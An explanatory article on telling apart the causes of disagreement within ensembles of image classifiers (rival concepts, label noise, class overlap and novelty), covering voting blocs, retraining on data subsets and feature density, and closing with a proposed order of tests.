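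A smaller third cluster of networks accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. That rule is correct for only three quarters of the source strings, so it isn't a rival concept, and the networks didn't use it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training. A lasting group of networks can therefore follow a rule that the source labels contradict. The networks also differed in size and training settings, and those with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, so an ensemble of networks with the same size and settings might not divide this way.

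However, changing only the random seed can be enough to split models into blocs. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of BERT that others had finetuned on natural language inference, varying only the seed. The copies fell into two groups. One relied on which words the two sentences shared, and the other was more sensitive to syntax. But they found the groups by checking whether a blend of two networks' weights still worked, rather than from votes, and the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary test data. Neither this experiment nor that of Li and colleagues added label noise, so neither shows how well blocs separate noise from rival concepts.

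Systematic noise can make the test fail. Suppose the 120 photos like C, the camel resembling a mislabeled source photo, all resemble the same mislabeled photo. The five members that trained on it will then vote "cow" on all 120, which creates a larger bloc than the real ambiguity does. Looking at the photos helps distinguish the two causes, because these 120 all look alike, whereas rival concepts should divide the members the same way on cows on sand and camels on grass. Dark photos can also produce what looks like a bloc if some members always lean slightly toward "cow" when the animal is hard to see.

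Ensemble members can also split into blocs because some learned the task and others didn't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that networks trained to add numbers split into successful and failing runs when tested on longer numbers, depending on the random seed. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) offers methods for detecting strongly dependent classifiers from their predictions, without labels. These methods might find blocs more reliably than counting splits, but they wouldn't explain why the blocs formed.

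### Retraining the ensemble

The disappearance of a dispute after the ensemble is retrained is not enough reason alone to dismiss it. The table shows what to expect for the three example photos, assuming each member trains on a random half of the source data.

| Change | Photo A, cow on sand | Photo B, too dark | Photo C, like a mislabeled camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same halves | Usually still split | Still split, with new sides | Still split, with the same sides |
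| New random halves | Usually still split | Still split, with new sides | Still split, with sides that follow the bad photo |
| Earlier stopping | May disappear | Still split | Disappears |
| Bad photo removed | Usually still split | Still split | Disappears |

All three disagreements can persist after retraining with new seeds and new random halves of the data, so persistence alone does little to identify the cause. Comparing the members' votes with the halves they trained on is more useful. On photo C, the members that vote "cow" are exactly those that trained on the mislabeled photo. With ten members and 1,000 source photos, about one unrelated photo will also match the votes by chance. With 20 members, the chance that any unrelated photo matches is about one in a thousand. You can then retrain without the suspected photo and see whether the disagreement disappears.

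This procedure can't distinguish a mislabeled example from an unusual one that is labeled correctly. If the source data contain a single, correctly labeled photo of a cow on sand, the ensemble members that trained on it may be the only ones to classify similar photos as "cow". In that case, removing the photo also ends the disagreement, so someone has to inspect the suspected example first.

Stopping training earlier removes disputes over memorized labels, but the members may not yet have learned different rules. It also makes errors less independent. When Jordan trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, accuracy varied between runs by 0.56 percentage points, compared with the 0.22 that independent errors would produce. Blocs among briefly trained members are therefore weaker evidence.

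Adding more label noise seems promising, because noise-driven disagreement should grow while hypothesis-driven disagreement stays put. Unfortunately, the overall rate can't separate them. Take a large ensemble whose members copy wrong labels independently at rate η and divide evenly between two concepts, which differ on a share *r* of target photos. Two members disagree on a fraction

*D* = ½ − ½(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η)²

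of the photos. Flipping a further share γ of the labels at random multiplies (1 − 2η) by (1 − 2γ). The gap between *D* and one half therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − 2γ)², whatever the original mix of causes. With 5 percent noise and no rival concepts, *D* is 9.5 percent. With no noise and concepts that differ on 19 percent of photos, it is also 9.5 percent. After you flip another 10 percent of the labels, both rates rise to 24.1 percent.

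Individual photos are more informative. Since you know which labels you flipped, you can examine the disputes those flips cause, including when they appear during training and how confident the ensemble members are. You can then compare these known false alarms with the unexplained disputes.

Retraining models to diagnose their disagreement is mostly a proposal, and the closest evidence is a reason for caution. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In the training questions, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main auxiliary. The two rules differ on a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

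Across 50 seeds, every model had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. On the sentences that distinguish the rules, the runs that stabilized ended near 0 or 100 percent accuracy, so each followed a single rule. Other runs kept switching between the rules from one checkpoint to the next. Disagreement that comes and goes between checkpoints can therefore reflect a real ambiguity.

New seeds can also fail to reveal the second rule. The models also practiced copying statements. When Qin and colleagues removed the copied statements that had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn sentence, no model learned to move the main verb, whatever its seed. Changing the mix of copied statements changed which rule the models tended to learn. A random half of the data keeps roughly the same mix, so it may be worth retraining on subsets that differ in kind, such as photos from different places.

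### Measuring how familiar a photo is

A network turns each photo into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a class. Feature density measures how common a photo's features are among the training photos. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, combine it with the entropy of a single network's prediction:

1. Train the network, then fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class.
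2. Calculate the density of a new input's features under these distributions. A low density means that the input is novel.
3. If the density is high, check the entropy of the prediction. High entropy then indicates class overlap.

This separates overlap from novelty because an input can be hard to classify and still be familiar. If the source data contain many dark photos, a new dark photo has common features but an uncertain prediction. The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) similarly distinguishes refusing to classify inputs near a class boundary from refusing to classify those far from the training data. It calls the first "ambiguity rejection", although the cause is class overlap rather than rival concepts.

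To test the idea, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificial digits to a standard collection of handwritten ones. They made the artificial digits with a generative model that blended pairs of digits, so that an image might pass for either. They trained networks on both clear and blended digits, then also showed them pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen.

Entropy separated the clear digits from the blended ones, but took almost any value on clothing. Density separated clothing from digits, but not clear digits from blended ones, so you need both measures to distinguish all three kinds of image. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same three kinds as a benchmark.

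Mukhoti and colleagues also used density to choose which digits to label next, from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 blended ones. With 240 labels, the network reached 70 percent accuracy. When digits were chosen by a single network's entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50 percent, because this method kept selecting blended digits. The epistemic score of a three-network ensemble also did well, so density's main advantage here is that it takes only one network.

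Density depends heavily on which features the network keeps. In two older types of network, images of clothing and digits had overlapping densities, a failure called feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues reduced it with a design that keeps unlike inputs apart. Their method did less well on harder images. It scored 59 to 63 with suitable networks, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, when telling ImageNet photos from a set of unfamiliar ones.

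Density doesn't identify rival concepts. Suppose a network keeps two features, one for the animal and one for the background. Cows on grass are centered on (1, 1) and camels on sand on (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction. A cow on sand, at (1, −1), is 8 standard deviations from both centers, so its density is extremely low. But the drone photo of a cow, which is novel without being ambiguous, could be just as far from both centers.

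Suppose one ensemble member keeps only the background and another keeps only the animal. The cow on sand is at −1 for the background member, exactly at the center of the camels, and at 1 for the animal member, exactly at the center of the cows. The photo is therefore perfectly typical of a different class for each member, so the density can be high even in the clearest case of concept ambiguity.

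Photo C also has a high density, because camels on sand are common. Density can therefore separate photos A and C if the network keeps both features, but not if each member keeps only one. Dirty-MNIST can't show which is more likely, because it contains overlap and novelty but no rival concepts. A direct test could give each digit its own color in training, then measure the density of digits in the wrong color.

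### An order for the tests

The following order is a proposal. It puts cheap tests first and removes some causes of false blocs before looking for blocs.

1. **Compare disagreement on held-out source photos and target photos.** This needs only predictions from the existing ensemble. A large rise is a reason to look for rival concepts, and a high source rate is a reason to check the labels. Continue even without a rise if the source data may contain exceptions.
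2. **Set aside the disputed photos on which each member is unsure by itself.** Use feature density to mark the rest as familiar or novel, but keep the novel ones, since cows on sand may be among them.
3. **Look for blocs among the remaining disputes.** Check whether the photos behind each bloc are varied or all look alike.
4. **Retrain on random subsets only if a bloc appears.** This is the most expensive test, and its main use is to find out whether the bloc depends on a few source photos.

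In the example with 200 disputed photos, the second step removes the 60 dark ones. If the 120 photos like C resemble many different mislabeled photos, the third step leaves about 21 photos, 20 of them like photo A. If all 120 resemble the same mislabeled photo, there are two blocs, and the fourth step traces the larger bloc to that photo. A person then needs to check one source label and answer a question about a cow on sand.
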